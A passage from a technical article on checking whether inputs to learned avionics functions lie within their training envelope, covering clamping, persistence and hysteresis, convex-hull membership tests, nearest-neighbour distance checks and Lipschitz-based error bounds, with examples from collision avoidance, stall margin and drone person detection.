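The aircraft are on course to collide, but the network's inputs describe an encounter in which the intruder passes 1,000 ft overhead, a normal vertical separation. The network may issue a weak advisory or none at all. If the envelope check runs after the clamp, it compares 100 ft/s with a limit of 100 ft/s and raises no alarm. Christensen and colleagues guarantee a correct advisory at every grid point, and this guarantee still holds because the advisory is correct for an intruder descending at 100 ft/s.

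Clamping is less dangerous when the resulting error makes the system more cautious. HCAS, the companion system for left and right turns, covers distances up to 56,000 ft, although the standard requires surveillance out to about 85,000 ft for head-on encounters. Clamping would make an intruder at 80,000 ft appear to be at 56,000 ft, so an error is more likely to produce an unnecessary advisory than a missing one. The developers therefore have to assess the limits of each input separately, and sometimes the upper and lower limits of the same input.

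Designers can also combine clamping with an alarm. The check compares the original value with the limits and raises the alarm, while the network runs on the clamped value and supplies an output until the fallback takes over. This works well for tiny violations, such as a reading of 140.1 m/s against a limit of 140 m/s. If the software clamps without recording the original value, nobody can later tell how often the aircraft left the envelope.

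Clamping the output raises a similar problem. Valot and colleagues limit the estimated weight to the range between the helicopter's operational empty weight and its maximum take-off weight, so the estimate alone could not show that a helicopter was overloaded. The developers of the river-flow model chose not to clamp its outputs, to avoid cutting off extreme but real values.

### Persistence, hysteresis and the fallback

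A function that runs ten times a second processes 36,000 samples an hour, so at a violation rate of 0.2 percent, about 72 of them would be out of bounds. The system cannot sensibly switch to a fallback for each one.

A persistence counter raises the alarm only after *k* violations in a row. The controller in the 1974 turbojet test waited for four. In this example, three in a row would occur about once in 3,500 hours if violations were independent, but real violations cluster because an aircraft that exceeds 140 m/s usually stays above it for some time. The counter therefore filters out single corrupted samples much more effectively than real departures from the envelope, as the developers want.

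The counter also delays every justified alarm by *k* − 1 sampling intervals. ACAS X updates its advisory about once a second, so waiting for three violations delays the alarm by two seconds, during which the intruder in the example descends another 300 ft. The developers have to decide which output the system uses during the delay. It can hold the last accepted output or run the network on clamped inputs, and either is reasonable only for a short time.

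When an aircraft flies at 140 m/s, close to the airspeed bound, gusts and sensor noise push the measured airspeed back and forth across the bound, and the system keeps switching between the learned function and its fallback. Engineers call this chattering. The stall warning on Air France flight 447 came and went in a similar way.

Hysteresis prevents chattering by using one threshold to raise the alarm and another to clear it. For example, the stall-margin check could raise an alarm above 140 m/s and clear it only below 137 m/s. The gap has to be wider than the usual noise and should lie inside the envelope. If the developers raised the alarm at 143 m/s and cleared it at 140 m/s, the network could run between those speeds without supporting data.

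The fallback after an alarm depends on the function. For the stall margin, it could be a cautious formula. For the helicopter's weight, the obvious candidate is today's method, which adds up the empty weight, fuel and payload and gives a deliberately pessimistic figure. Torens and colleagues hand control to a human pilot. In their design, a warning light comes on when the check rejects an image, and a display shows how many images it has rejected in total and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot still sees the camera picture and can look for people on the landing site. Torens and colleagues also suggest warning levels inside the limits, so that the pilot has time to prepare before the function becomes unavailable.

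EASA's guidance, as Torens and colleagues interpret it, requires a way to disable the learned component and a system that takes over, but does not specify whether the component may be turned back on when the input returns to the envelope. Disabling it for the rest of the flight prevents chattering, but one brief gust could then leave the crew without it for hours. This is acceptable only if violations are rare or the fallback is nearly as good. Allowing the component to turn back on improves availability but requires a second counter, so that the system waits for a run of accepted samples. The question hardly arises for the helicopter, because the network estimates the weight only at take-off and starts afresh each time.

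### Flight tests with a person detector

Torens and colleagues tested the limits they had set on a six-rotor drone near Cochstedt, Germany, in October 2022. Height, speed, camera angle and geofence each had a separate sub-monitor, and another monitor computed the image properties.

The team regularly flew its drones at up to 10 m/s and found that the first images at those speeds were clear, so it kept 10 m/s as the limit. The camera pointed straight down, and the 10° limit was an estimate of how far the drone would tilt when it accelerated or braked.

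The drone flew the same waypoints on all twelve flights, and mannequins stood in for people on every flight except the first. The team deliberately violated at least one limit on six flights. The violations included heights of 10, 15 and 80 m, a speed of 15 m/s, and camera tilts of 45° forwards and backwards. The team picked 587 images at random and marked 684 objects in them by hand. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between its box and a marked box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

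| | All flights | Images within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were correct) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall (share of marked objects that were detected) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Within the limits, the detector missed 13 percent of the objects, compared with 49 percent overall. The detector was the same in both cases, so the gain came entirely from leaving out images on which it performed badly. In those images, the pilot would have to find the objects. A miss rate of 13 percent is still high for a system that protects people on a landing site. The detector can process up to 15 images a second while the drone hovers, which gives it many chances to find a person, but successive images are so similar that it may well miss the same person repeatedly.

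The test shows that the detector performs worse in flight conditions far outside the limits, but it provides little evidence about whether the limits are in the right place. No flight had a planned height between 40 and 80 m, so an upper limit of 45 m or 75 m would have given almost the same result as the chosen 50 m. The results also combine height, speed and camera angle, so they do not show how much each limit contributed. One flight within the limits had a planned height of 20 m, the lower limit, where normal variations in height would cause a monitor to chatter if it had no hysteresis.

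For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The planned height, speed and camera angle were all within their limits, so only the image properties could reveal the fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy were about the same as on the other flights. The edge amount was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any limit between those values would have separated the taped images from the rest. This is encouraging, but it comes from one kind of blur over one airfield. A slightly dirty lens could produce values between 0.01 and 0.1.

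The monitors were not connected to the autopilot during these flights, so the tests did not cover switching to a fallback. The monitors also ran on the same computer as the detector. Independent hardware matters for certification because a single fault in a shared computer could disable both.

### Hidden extrapolation

Suppose the stall-margin function receives an airspeed of 130 m/s and an angle of attack of 11°. The check accepts both values because they are within their bounds of 60 to 140 m/s and 1.8° to 15.6°. But at 130 m/s, the angles in the training data lie between 2.0° and 3.3°, and angles of 11° occur only at airspeeds below about 71 m/s. Using the function on this input is called hidden extrapolation, because the combination never occurred in the training data even though each value is within its bounds.

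An angle of attack of 11° at 130 m/s would produce about 4.3 times the lift of steady level flight. Either the aircraft is in a violent pull-up or a sensor is wrong. In both cases the crew needs a reliable stall margin, and the network has no training data from which to estimate one.

Even in this small example, the curved band of training data fills only about 19 percent of the accepted rectangle. A teaching page from the University of Texas at Austin illustrates the same problem with a new point that lies outside a roughly elliptical set of data. According to the page, this kind of extrapolation is harder to detect than extrapolation in a single variable.

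Checking each input against its own minimum and maximum can accept regions with no training data, and this problem grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose the training data fill a ball that just touches every face of a cube. The minimum and maximum of each input then describe the cube, so the check accepts everything in it. The ball's share of the cube's volume is π^(*d*/2) / (2^*d* Γ(*d*/2 + 1)), where *d* is the number of inputs and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

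| Number of inputs | Share of the cube that the ball fills |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

With ten inputs, 99.75 percent of the accepted volume contains no data. The share of unfamiliar inputs that the check misses may differ from this figure, because the aircraft does not visit all parts of the box equally often. Aerodynamics rules out many of the input combinations in the empty volume, and others require an extreme manoeuvre or a fault, but the bounds accept them all.

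If the engineers know how the inputs are related, they can add a bound on a derived quantity. In the stall-margin data, the ratio α/α_ref(*V*) always lies between 0.8 and 1.3. At 130 m/s and 11° it is 4.3, so one more pair of limits, on this ratio, excludes that point. Together with the bounds on airspeed, these limits describe the data band exactly. EASA's definition of the operational design domain, which Torens and colleagues quote, also allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another.

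If no formula is available, the developers can divide the airspeed into intervals and record separate limits on the angle of attack for each. Between 120 and 140 m/s, the largest angle in the data is 3.9°, so the check would reject 11°. This works with two inputs, but with five, dividing four of them into ten intervals each gives 10,000 combinations. Each combination needs its own pair of limits on the fifth input, and many would contain few records or none.

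## Testing whether an input lies in the convex hull of the data

Bounding a derived quantity works only if the engineers know how the inputs are related. A convex hull can be computed from the data without that knowledge. It is the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, where convex means that the line segment between any two points in the region stays inside it. With two inputs, the hull is the polygon that a rubber band would form around the points. With one input, it is the interval from the smallest value to the largest, the same as a pair of per-input bounds.

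*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) credits Courrieu with first using the convex hull, in 1994, as the region in which to trust a neural network. The hull always lies inside the box of per-input bounds, because an average of the training values cannot fall outside their range. A hull check therefore flags every input that a bounds check flags, and many others.

### Two ways to test membership

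Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training points. Software can therefore test an input *x* by looking for weights λ₁, …, λₙ that satisfy

Σᵢ λᵢ*x*ᵢ = *x*, Σᵢ λᵢ = 1 and λᵢ ≥ 0 for every *i*

If such weights exist, *x* is inside the hull. Checking whether they exist is a linear programme, a problem with linear equations and inequalities for which efficient solvers have long existed. A solver normally also minimises an objective function, but here it only has to determine whether a solution exists.

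An early source for this test is King and Zeng's *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), a political science paper about which "what if" questions researchers can answer from a data set. In their country records, Poland as an autocracy in 1990 lies inside the hull, but Canada as an autocracy in 1996 lies outside it, so any estimate of what would have happened in Canada depends more on the chosen model than on the data. Statisticians already defined extrapolation by the hull, but King and Zeng found no practical applications with more than one or two variables, because people assumed they had to compute the hull first. The linear programme avoids that step. After developing it, King and Zeng learned that Kallay had published a related solution in 1986, which almost nobody had cited.

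With *n* training points of *d* variables each, the programme has *n* unknown weights and *d* + 1 equations. The aircraft has to store the training points and solve the programme again for each new input. The angle-of-attack estimator of Lerro and colleagues has 13,248 training records of seven variables after pruning, so its programme would have 13,248 weights and eight equations, and the aircraft would have to store about 370 kilobytes of data.

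The same question can be turned round. If *x* is outside the hull, some flat surface separates it from all the training points. *Likelihood-based Inference for Exponential-Family Random Graph Models via Linear Programming* (2022) describes a programme that searches for this surface:

minimise *z*₀ + *z*·*x*, subject to *z*₀ + *z*·*x*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every *i*

A negative minimum means that *x* is outside the convex hull. Limits on the size of *z* keep the minimum finite. This version has only *d* + 1 unknowns but *n* inequalities.

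Either answer comes with evidence that is easy to check. For an input outside the hull, the evidence is the separating surface, which is defined by *d* + 1 numbers. For an input inside, it is a set of weights on the training records, of which at most *d* + 1 need to be non-zero. With seven input variables, an engineer therefore needs to look at no more than eight training records to judge whether they resemble the input.

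The alternative is to compute the hull on the ground and store its flat faces, or facets. Each facet gives one inequality, and together the inequalities form the system *Ax* ≤ *b*. In flight, the software calculates one weighted sum per facet and compares it with a limit. This check needs no solver or training data on board, and its running time is fixed. Per-input bounds have the same form, but each row of *A* involves only one input.

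The difficulty is the number of facets, which can grow in proportion to *n*^⌊*d*/2⌋, where ⌊*d*/2⌋ is half the number of inputs, rounded down. An algorithm that Chazelle published in 1993 computes the hull in time proportional to *n* log *n* + *n*^⌊*d*/2⌋, according to *Least Squares Estimation of a Quasiconvex Regression Function* (2020). The largest possible numbers of facets for 1,000 training points are:

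| Number of inputs | Facets, at most |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 498,500 |
| 6 | 165 million |
| 10 | 8.1 trillion |

In the worst case with six inputs, the hull's inequalities would take up 4.6 gigabytes in single precision, more than the lookup table that the ACAS Xu networks were meant to replace. Real data usually produce far fewer facets, but developers must compute the hull to find out how many. King and Zeng reported that people had rarely attempted problems with more than eight or nine variables. By contrast, the linear programme for 1,000 points and ten inputs has 1,000 weights and 11 equations.

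Developers can shrink the linear programme by deleting every training point that is not a vertex (corner) of the hull, since only the vertices determine its shape. They have to remove corrupted records first, because the vertices are the most extreme points in the data and a corrupted record could be one of them.

### The two-input example

For the stall-margin function, the hull check rejects the input of 130 m/s and 11° that the bounds check accepted. All the training data satisfy

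α + 0.16*V* ≤ 25.3

with α in degrees and *V* in metres per second. At 130 m/s and 11° the left side is 31.8, so this line separates the input from the data. The highest angle that the hull contains at 130 m/s is about 4.5°, compared with 3.3° in the data.

Now suppose the sensors report 100 m/s and 7°. The angles in the data at this speed stop at about 5.6°. An aircraft flying at 7° would generate about 1.6 times the lift of steady level flight, as in a turn with roughly 50° of bank, while the data go up to 1.3 times. The hull check nevertheless accepts the input. If the training data include a record at 60 m/s and 12° and another at 140 m/s and 2°, a weight of one half on each reproduces it exactly:

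½ × 60 + ½ × 140 = 100 m/s and ½ × 12° + ½ × 2° = 7°

One of these records describes slow flight at a high angle of attack, and the other describes fast flight at a low angle. Neither provides much information about a hard turn at 100 m/s.

The error arises because the data form a curved band. Its lower edge curves outward, so the hull follows it closely. Its upper edge curves inward, so the hull cuts straight across from the highest angle at 60 m/s to the highest angle at 140 m/s, passing through 9.2° at 100 m/s. The hull is a large improvement on the bounds, covering 37 percent of the rectangle they accept, but the data fill only about half of the hull.

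A nonlinear change of variables can help, but changing the units would not, because rescaling does not affect which points lie inside the hull. If the software takes the logarithm of both inputs, the two curved edges of the band become straight and parallel, because log α + 2 log *V* always lies between two constants. The transformed band is a parallelogram, so a hull around it fits almost exactly and rejects 7° at 100 m/s. This works only because the engineers know that the angle varies with the inverse square of the speed, and with that knowledge they could have used a bound on the ratio instead. King and Zeng similarly suggest adding known nonlinear terms as extra variables, but they advise against adding terms on speculation, because an unnecessary term can place an ordinary point outside the hull.

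### Regions with holes and bends

Christensen and colleagues measured how much a convex hull wrongly accepts, and compared the hull with their own kernel method, which draws a region around individual records. They took the recorded states of the experimental vertical collision-avoidance system and removed the 62,192 in which the aircraft were within 300 ft of each other in height and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. They then tested whether each method accepted held-out points from the removed region.

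| Method | Removed region wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 54.7% |
| Kernel method | 4.2% |
| Kernel method, given the removed points as counterexamples | 0.55% |

The removed region lies between encounters with the intruder above and encounters with the intruder below. Averaging one of each can easily give a point inside the region, so the convex hull extends across it. The region also covers the most dangerous moments of an encounter, when an answer without supporting data would do the most harm.

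The comparison puts the hull at a disadvantage because the team deliberately created a hole in the data. It does not show how often a hull would be wrong in ordinary flight, where states in the hole may be rare. It also measures only wrong acceptances, which a method can keep low by rejecting much good data.

Christensen and colleagues tested for both kinds of error on synthetic shapes. They drew 1,000 points from each of three two-dimensional regions and measured the overlap between the true and reconstructed regions, which is their shared area divided by the total area they cover.

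| True region | Overlap, hull | Overlap, kernel method |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.898 | 0.892 |
| Two separate discs | 0.488 | 0.855 |
| Banana shape | 0.338 | 0.775 |

The hull loses about half its overlap on the two discs because it includes the corridor between them, which has the same area as the discs. The banana shape resembles the stall-margin data but bends more.

On the ring, the hull did slightly better than the kernel method. The ring has an outer radius of 4 and an inner radius of 1, so the hole is only a sixteenth of the full disc, and a hull that covers it can still reach an overlap of 0.94. But the points the hull wrongly accepted were on average 0.358 from the edge of the true region, against 0.144 for the kernel method. The kernel method's errors were mostly in a thin band around the data, where the learned component may still be accurate, whereas the hull accepted points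 in the middle of the hole, the part of the disc farthest from any data.

### How many inputs a hull can handle

With more inputs, a hull increasingly makes the opposite mistake and rejects ordinary data. The exchangeability argument for per-input bounds also gives the rate at which this happens. A new sample lies outside the hull of the *N* training records exactly when it is a vertex of the hull of all *N* + 1 points. Each point has the same chance of being the new one, so

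P(*x* outside the hull) = E[number of vertices] / (*N* + 1)

With one input, the hull has two vertices, which gives the 2/(*N* + 1) found earlier. A large share of the points are vertices when there are many inputs, because a point only has to be the most extreme in one of many possible directions to be a vertex.

A convex hull can miss much of the region its data came from even in five dimensions. Another of Christensen and colleagues' synthetic regions is five-dimensional and convex, so a hull of points drawn from it cannot accept anything outside it. With 1,000 points, the hull scored 0.632 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.856 for the kernel method. Since the hull test gives only a yes or no and accepted nothing wrongly, its score corresponds to containing roughly 60 percent of the region. New inputs from the remaining 40 percent would cause alarms even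 though they come from the same source as the data.

Adding data only slowly reduces the share of the region that the hull misses. For a region with a smooth boundary, that share eventually shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−2/(*d* + 1)), where *N* is the number of data points and *d* is the number of inputs. Halving it takes eight times as much data with five inputs and about 1,400 times as much with twenty.

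Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above about 100 dimensions a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of any realistic data set. They cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for samples drawn independently and uniformly from a *d*-dimensional ball. As *d* grows, the probability that a new sample lies in the hull tends to zero if

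*N* < 2^(*d*/2) / *d*

With 100 dimensions, the limit on *N* is about 11 trillion. The paper also states that the probability tends to one if *N* is above this limit. This cannot be correct, because the hull of *N* points in a ball fills at most *N*/2^*d* of the ball's volume.

The proof of that ceiling covers the hull with small balls. For each training point *x*ᵢ, take the ball whose diameter is the line from the centre of the large ball to *x*ᵢ. This diameter is at most half that of the large ball, so each small ball has at most 1/2^*d* of the large ball's volume. Any point *y* outside all the small balls is also outside the hull. With the centre as origin, such a point satisfies *y*·*x*ᵢ < *y*·*y* for every training point, so all the data lie on one side of the flat surface through *y* at right angles to *y*. The hull of *n* samples therefore fills at most *n*/2^*d* of the large ball,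 which is 4.8 percent for 50,000 samples in 20 dimensions. To fill a fixed share of the ball, the number of samples has to grow at least like 2^*d*, the same order that Balestriero and colleagues give when they discuss their experiments.

Real data are rarely spread evenly through a ball. In 20 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, whereas measurements tend to cluster around typical values. Balestriero and colleagues tested three image datasets, each with 50,000 to 1 million training images. They converted each image into 512 numbers, using either a random projection or a neural network, and kept 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random.

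| Number of dimensions | Test pictures inside the hull |
|---|---|
| 10 | 81% to 95% |
| 20 | 12% to 52% |
| 30 | 0% to 22% |

They also found that the amount of data the hull needs depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. If ten inputs always lie in a flat four-dimensional space, the hull needs no more data than it would for four inputs. If the inputs follow a single curve that bends through all ten dimensions, it needs as much as for ten. Linear relationships between flight parameters therefore reduce the data required, but curved ones do not.

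A flat hull can also exclude flights that barely differ from the training data. Suppose the inputs include total weight and fuel weight, and every training flight carried the same payload. The difference between the two weights is then constant, so the hull has no thickness in that direction. One extra suitcase, or a rounding error, puts the next flight outside. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, point out that the hull is always flat when there are more input variables than records, and call it useless in that case.

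For whole images, hull membership gives no information. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in two standard collections lay outside the hull of the training images. For one collection, the same held in a 64-dimensional layer near the output of a trained network. A hull check on a runway detector's pixels would therefore raise an alarm on practically every frame, even though networks classify most such images correctly.

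Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts this geometry but disputes the conclusion that networks extrapolate. He studied image classifiers whose last hidden layer has 128 units. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed the 128 activities into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstructed them. The classifier worked as well as before with only four to eight numbers. When compressed to two to eight numbers, nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training images, and with 16, about half did.

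The two sides mostly test hull membership in different spaces. A nonlinear transformation can move a point into the hull, just as taking logarithms moved the input of 100 m/s and 7° out of it. Whether networks interpolate depends on which space one considers natural, and a developer does not have to settle that. However, a check in the compressed space would depend on the autoencoder, which is itself a learned component. Compression could remove the unusual features of an unfamiliar input and place it inside the hull.

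Bonnasse-Gahot's comparison of hull membership with distance to the nearest training image is more useful for an envelope check. In the 16-dimensional space, he used both to predict whether the network would classify an image correctly. Distance contributed most. Hull membership also helped in some cases, but not reliably across networks and data sets. Images just outside the hull but close to a training image were usually classified correctly, while images inside it but far from all training images were misclassified more often.

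Barbiero and colleagues measured how much accuracy changes at the edge of the hull for more ordinary data. They trained three types of classifier on 109 public data sets with numerical inputs and scored them on held-out samples using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a best value of 1.

| Classifier | F1 inside the hull | F1 outside the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.78 |
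| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.82 |

All three did worse outside the hull, but only by 0.04 to 0.09. The held-out samples came from the same data sets as the training samples, so those outside the hull were probably not far outside. An alarm on such an input would usually be a false alarm. These figures are weak evidence of performance in a truly new flight condition.

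Learned flight functions often have between five and twenty inputs, and the hull test goes from workable to impractical over that range. With five inputs and many thousands of varied records, it should accept most ordinary samples. With ten, the picture experiments suggest it would reject between one sample in twenty and one in five, even with 50,000 records. With twenty, it might reject most of them. Flight parameters are probably more closely related to each other than randomly chosen picture features, which would lower these rejection rates, but 50,000 records from a few flights contain far less variety than 50,000 separate pictures. Developers can measure the rate on their own data by leaving out one flight at a time, building the hull from the others and counting how many of the omitted samples fall outside.

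### Several smaller hulls

Dividing the data into groups and drawing a hull around each can help with holes and bends in the data. The check accepts an input if at least one of the hulls contains it. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021) propose this in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* for software that searches for the best decision according to a learned model. Such a search tends to end at extreme values, where the model may be wrong, so they restrict it to the hull of the data. Where the hull includes regions with few or no records, they first cluster the data to find the dense groups.

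In the stall-margin example, the developers can simply divide the data by airspeed:

| Number of hulls | Accepted area outside the data band, relative to the band | Highest angle accepted at 80 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 12.4° |
| 2 | 29% | 10.6° |
| 4 | 8% | 8.8° |

The highest angle in the data at 80 m/s is also 8.8°. Even two hulls that meet at 100 m/s are enough to reject the input of 100 m/s and 7°.

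Excluding a hole from the hulls takes more pieces. If the developers cut the synthetic ring into two halves, the two hulls together still cover the whole hole. With four quarters, the hulls cover 36 percent of the hole, and with eight pieces 10 percent. A clustering algorithm does not take the hole's location into account, so its cuts may leave more of the hole covered.

The groups should overlap slightly or share the records at their borders. If one group ends at 99.8 m/s and the next begins at 100.3 m/s, an aircraft at 100 m/s is between the hulls and triggers an alarm, even though the data cover the surrounding speeds well. An aircraft that accelerates through the whole range would trigger an alarm at every border.

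Dividing the data also makes the high-dimensional problem worse. Each hull has fewer points, so a larger share of them are vertices and more new samples fall outside the hull. A group needs at least *d* + 1 points to enclose any volume, and far more to enclose a useful volume. The method therefore suits functions with few inputs and a lot of data. Christensen and colleagues also built clustered hulls from their collision-avoidance records, but compared them only with the region from their kernel method, so it is unknown how much of the removed region the clustered hulls would have excluded.

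To reduce false alarms, Maragno and colleagues enlarge the hull to include any input *x* within a distance ε of it. The test remains a linear programme if the distance is the largest absolute difference in any one input variable, or the sum of the absolute differences. Unlike the original hull, the enlarged one depends on how the developers scale the input variables. The margin widens the accepted region on all sides, including where the hull was already too large.

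Developers with many inputs can instead draw separate hulls for small sets of related inputs, such as airspeed with angle of attack, or altitude with engine power. The check accepts an input only if every hull contains the corresponding values. Two-dimensional hulls are polygons with few corners, so they take little memory to store as inequalities and rarely reject ordinary data. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, which is still manageable. Any input that passes the full hull check also passes this one, so this check never raises more alarms. However, it misses combinations that are unusual only when three or more inputs are considered together, and each polygon still includes empty regions where the data for its pair of inputs follow a curve.

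## Measuring the distance to the nearest training data

A distance check accepts an input only if the training data contain a point close to it, so the accepted region can follow a curved band or exclude a hole in the data. A convex hull also accepts empty regions because it includes every average of the training points, however far apart they are.

Let *d*ₖ(*x*) be the distance from the input *x* to the *k*-th closest training point. The check raises an alarm when

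*d*ₖ(*x*) > *r*

for a fixed radius *r*. With *k* = 1, the accepted region is the union of balls of radius *r* around the training points. A larger *k* makes the check less sensitive to single bad records. A corrupted airspeed of 240 m/s creates its own small accepted ball if *k* = 1, but if *k* = 5, an input near it passes only if four other records are also nearby. Flight data weaken this protection, because equipment that samples ten times a second can store five almost identical records in half a second. Developers can merge near-duplicates first, or count only neighbours from different flights.

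### Scaling and the choice of metric

If the developers divide each input of the stall-margin function by its training range, 80 m/s for airspeed and 13.8° for the angle of attack, the distance between two inputs is

√((Δ*V*/80)² + (Δα/13.8)²)

The hull check wrongly accepted the input of 100 m/s and 7°. The closest point in the data band is at about 96 m/s and 6.1°, so the input lies about 0.08 from the data. A distance check would reject it with a radius of 0.05 but accept it with a radius of 0.1.

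An input of 143 m/s and 2° is just beyond the fastest training data. Its scaled distance is 0.04, half that of the hard turn at 100 m/s. Without scaling, the fast input is farther from the data than the hard turn, at 3.0 versus 1.4. The scaling therefore determines which of the two inputs triggers an alarm first, whichever radius the developers choose.

Dividing by the range is conventional but can work poorly. It treats a change of 80 m/s as equivalent to a change of 13.8°, although the stall margin may respond much more to one than to the other. Engineers who know roughly how sensitive the correct output is to each input can use that to set the scale.

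The way of combining the differences matters too. For the input of 100 m/s and 7°, three common metrics give:

| Metric | Distance to the data |
|---|---|
| Largest single difference | 0.06 |
| Square root of the summed squares | 0.08 |
| Sum of the differences | 0.10 |

With a radius of 0.07, the input passes only under the largest-difference metric. That metric is also the easiest to explain to a reviewer, because an accepted input matches at least one training record to within 5.6 m/s and 1.0°.

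The Mahalanobis distance accounts for both the spread of the inputs and the correlations between them. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (2026), a paper about learned models of fusion plasmas, uses it for one of its two alarms. If software measures this distance from the mean of the data, the accepted region is a single ellipsoid, which covers holes and bends in the data much as a convex hull does.

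Angles and categories need different distance measures from ordinary numbers. In their study of the collision-avoidance systems VCAS and HCAS, Christensen and colleagues treat bearing and relative heading as ordinary numbers. This can cause false alarms, because 179° and −179° count as far apart although they differ by only 2°. Christensen and colleagues also treat the code number of the previous advisory as a coordinate, which they consider appropriate for VCAS because neighbouring codes stand for similar commands. However, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), which presents the two systems, lists "do not climb" directly before "do not descend". If the codes follow that order, two opposite commands have neighbouring codes. A safer design measures angles the shorter way round the circle and compares an input only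 with records that have the same previous advisory.

*Assurance monitoring of learning enabled cyber physical systems using inductive conformal prediction* states that nearest-neighbour methods do not scale to camera images and other inputs with very many dimensions, and instead uses distances in a representation computed by a neural network. As with hulls in a compressed space, the representation may omit what is unusual about an input.

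### What a distance can guarantee

If the developers know how steeply the functions involved can change, the distance to the nearest training data can put a limit on the learned function's error inside the accepted region, which per-input bounds and hulls do not.

Let *h* be the network, *f* the true function and *x*′ the closest training point, at a distance δ from *x*. A slope bound *L*, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant, is a number such that the function never changes by more than *L* times the distance between two inputs. The error at *x* can be split into three parts:

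|*h*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ |*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)| + |*h*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*′)| + |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)|

The middle part is the network's error at the training point, which the developers can calculate because they have the correct output there. The slope bounds limit the other two:

error at *x* ≤ error at *x*′ + (*L*ₕ + *L*_f) × δ

For example, a network that estimates an angle might have an error of 0.3° at the closest training point, with slope bounds of 3° per unit of scaled distance for the network and 2° for the true function. At a distance of 0.1 from that point, the error is at most 0.3° + (3° + 2°) × 0.1 = 0.8°. If the aircraft can tolerate an error of 0.8°, the radius can be 0.1.

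For the stall-margin function, the same formula gives a much weaker bound. Each extra degree of angle of attack removes one degree of margin, so the true function changes by at least 13.8° per unit of scaled distance, and a good network must be about as steep. At 100 m/s and 7°, the bound is at least 0.3° + 27.6 × 0.08, or about 2.5°. The bound is pessimistic because the formula adds the two slopes as though the functions changed in opposite directions, whereas a good network changes in the same direction as the true function.

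Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, avoid this by bounding the slope of the error *h* − *f* itself. They use neural networks to predict how a robot will move, and let the robot plan only within a trusted domain made of balls around training points. Inside this domain, the prediction error is at most the slope bound times the largest distance from any point to its nearest training point, plus the largest training error. A follow-up, *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021), uses the error at each training point instead of the largest one, so the bound varies from place to place and plans can stay where the model is most accurate.

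The weak premise is the bound on the slope of the true function, or of an error that includes that function. Software can derive a bound for the network from its weights, although Knuth and colleagues found that a method for tight bounds could not handle networks as large as theirs. The true function is known only at the recorded points. The bound must be at least as large as the slope between any two records, but the records don't show whether the function has a sharp step between them. The guarantee requires an upper bound, and Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that samples can give only a lower confidence bound on the slope unless they include every possible input.

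Many papers assume that a slope bound is available. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes a known bound for the true system and justifies this by citing the many methods for estimating one. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) calls the estimate critical prior knowledge and describes a common way to get it. The software draws many pairs of records, finds the steepest slope among them, and repeats this to collect a set of maxima. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and uses the distribution's upper end point as the slope bound.

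Knuth and colleagues estimate their bounds this way and add a margin so that each has a 97.5 percent probability of being high enough. They need three bounds, so the probability that all of them are high enough is about 93 percent. Even this figure holds only in the limit of infinitely many sampled pairs. The method also assumes that the true system has no randomness, because two records with the same inputs and slightly different outputs would imply an infinite slope. Sensor noise in flight records causes the same problem. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) points out that estimation also gets harder with more input variables.

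The approach worked well in simulation despite its weak premise. For a quadrotor with six state variables and six controls, Knuth and colleagues guaranteed that the aircraft would stay within 0.134 of its planned path. Across 100 random pairs of start and goal, the largest deviation was about 0.01. With a planner that ignored the distance to the training data, the quadrotor strayed from its planned paths by 10.6 on average. The comparison is stronger evidence for staying close to the data than for the bound, since a slope estimate several times too low might have passed the same test.

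Bounds of this kind can also fail. In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) build networks whose error bound grows with the distance to the nearest training point. The true error exceeded the bounds from their previous method in up to 8.2 percent of cases, and they attribute that method's unreliability to heuristic choices in dividing the slope bound among the parts of the network. The new method had no violations on the same tests, but it still requires a known slope bound for the true function. Avionics developers would need to justify that bound from physics, for example with an aerodynamic model or wind-tunnel tests, and make sure it covers abrupt effects such as the stall.

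### How much data coverage takes

The guarantee is useful only if ordinary inputs are close to training points, and this takes far more data as the number of input variables grows. Suppose there are *d* variables, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and every possible input must be within 0.1 of some sample in every variable. Each sample covers a cube with sides of 0.2 and a volume of 0.2^*d*, so covering the unit cube takes at least 1/0.2^*d* = 5^*d* samples.

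| Number of inputs | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |

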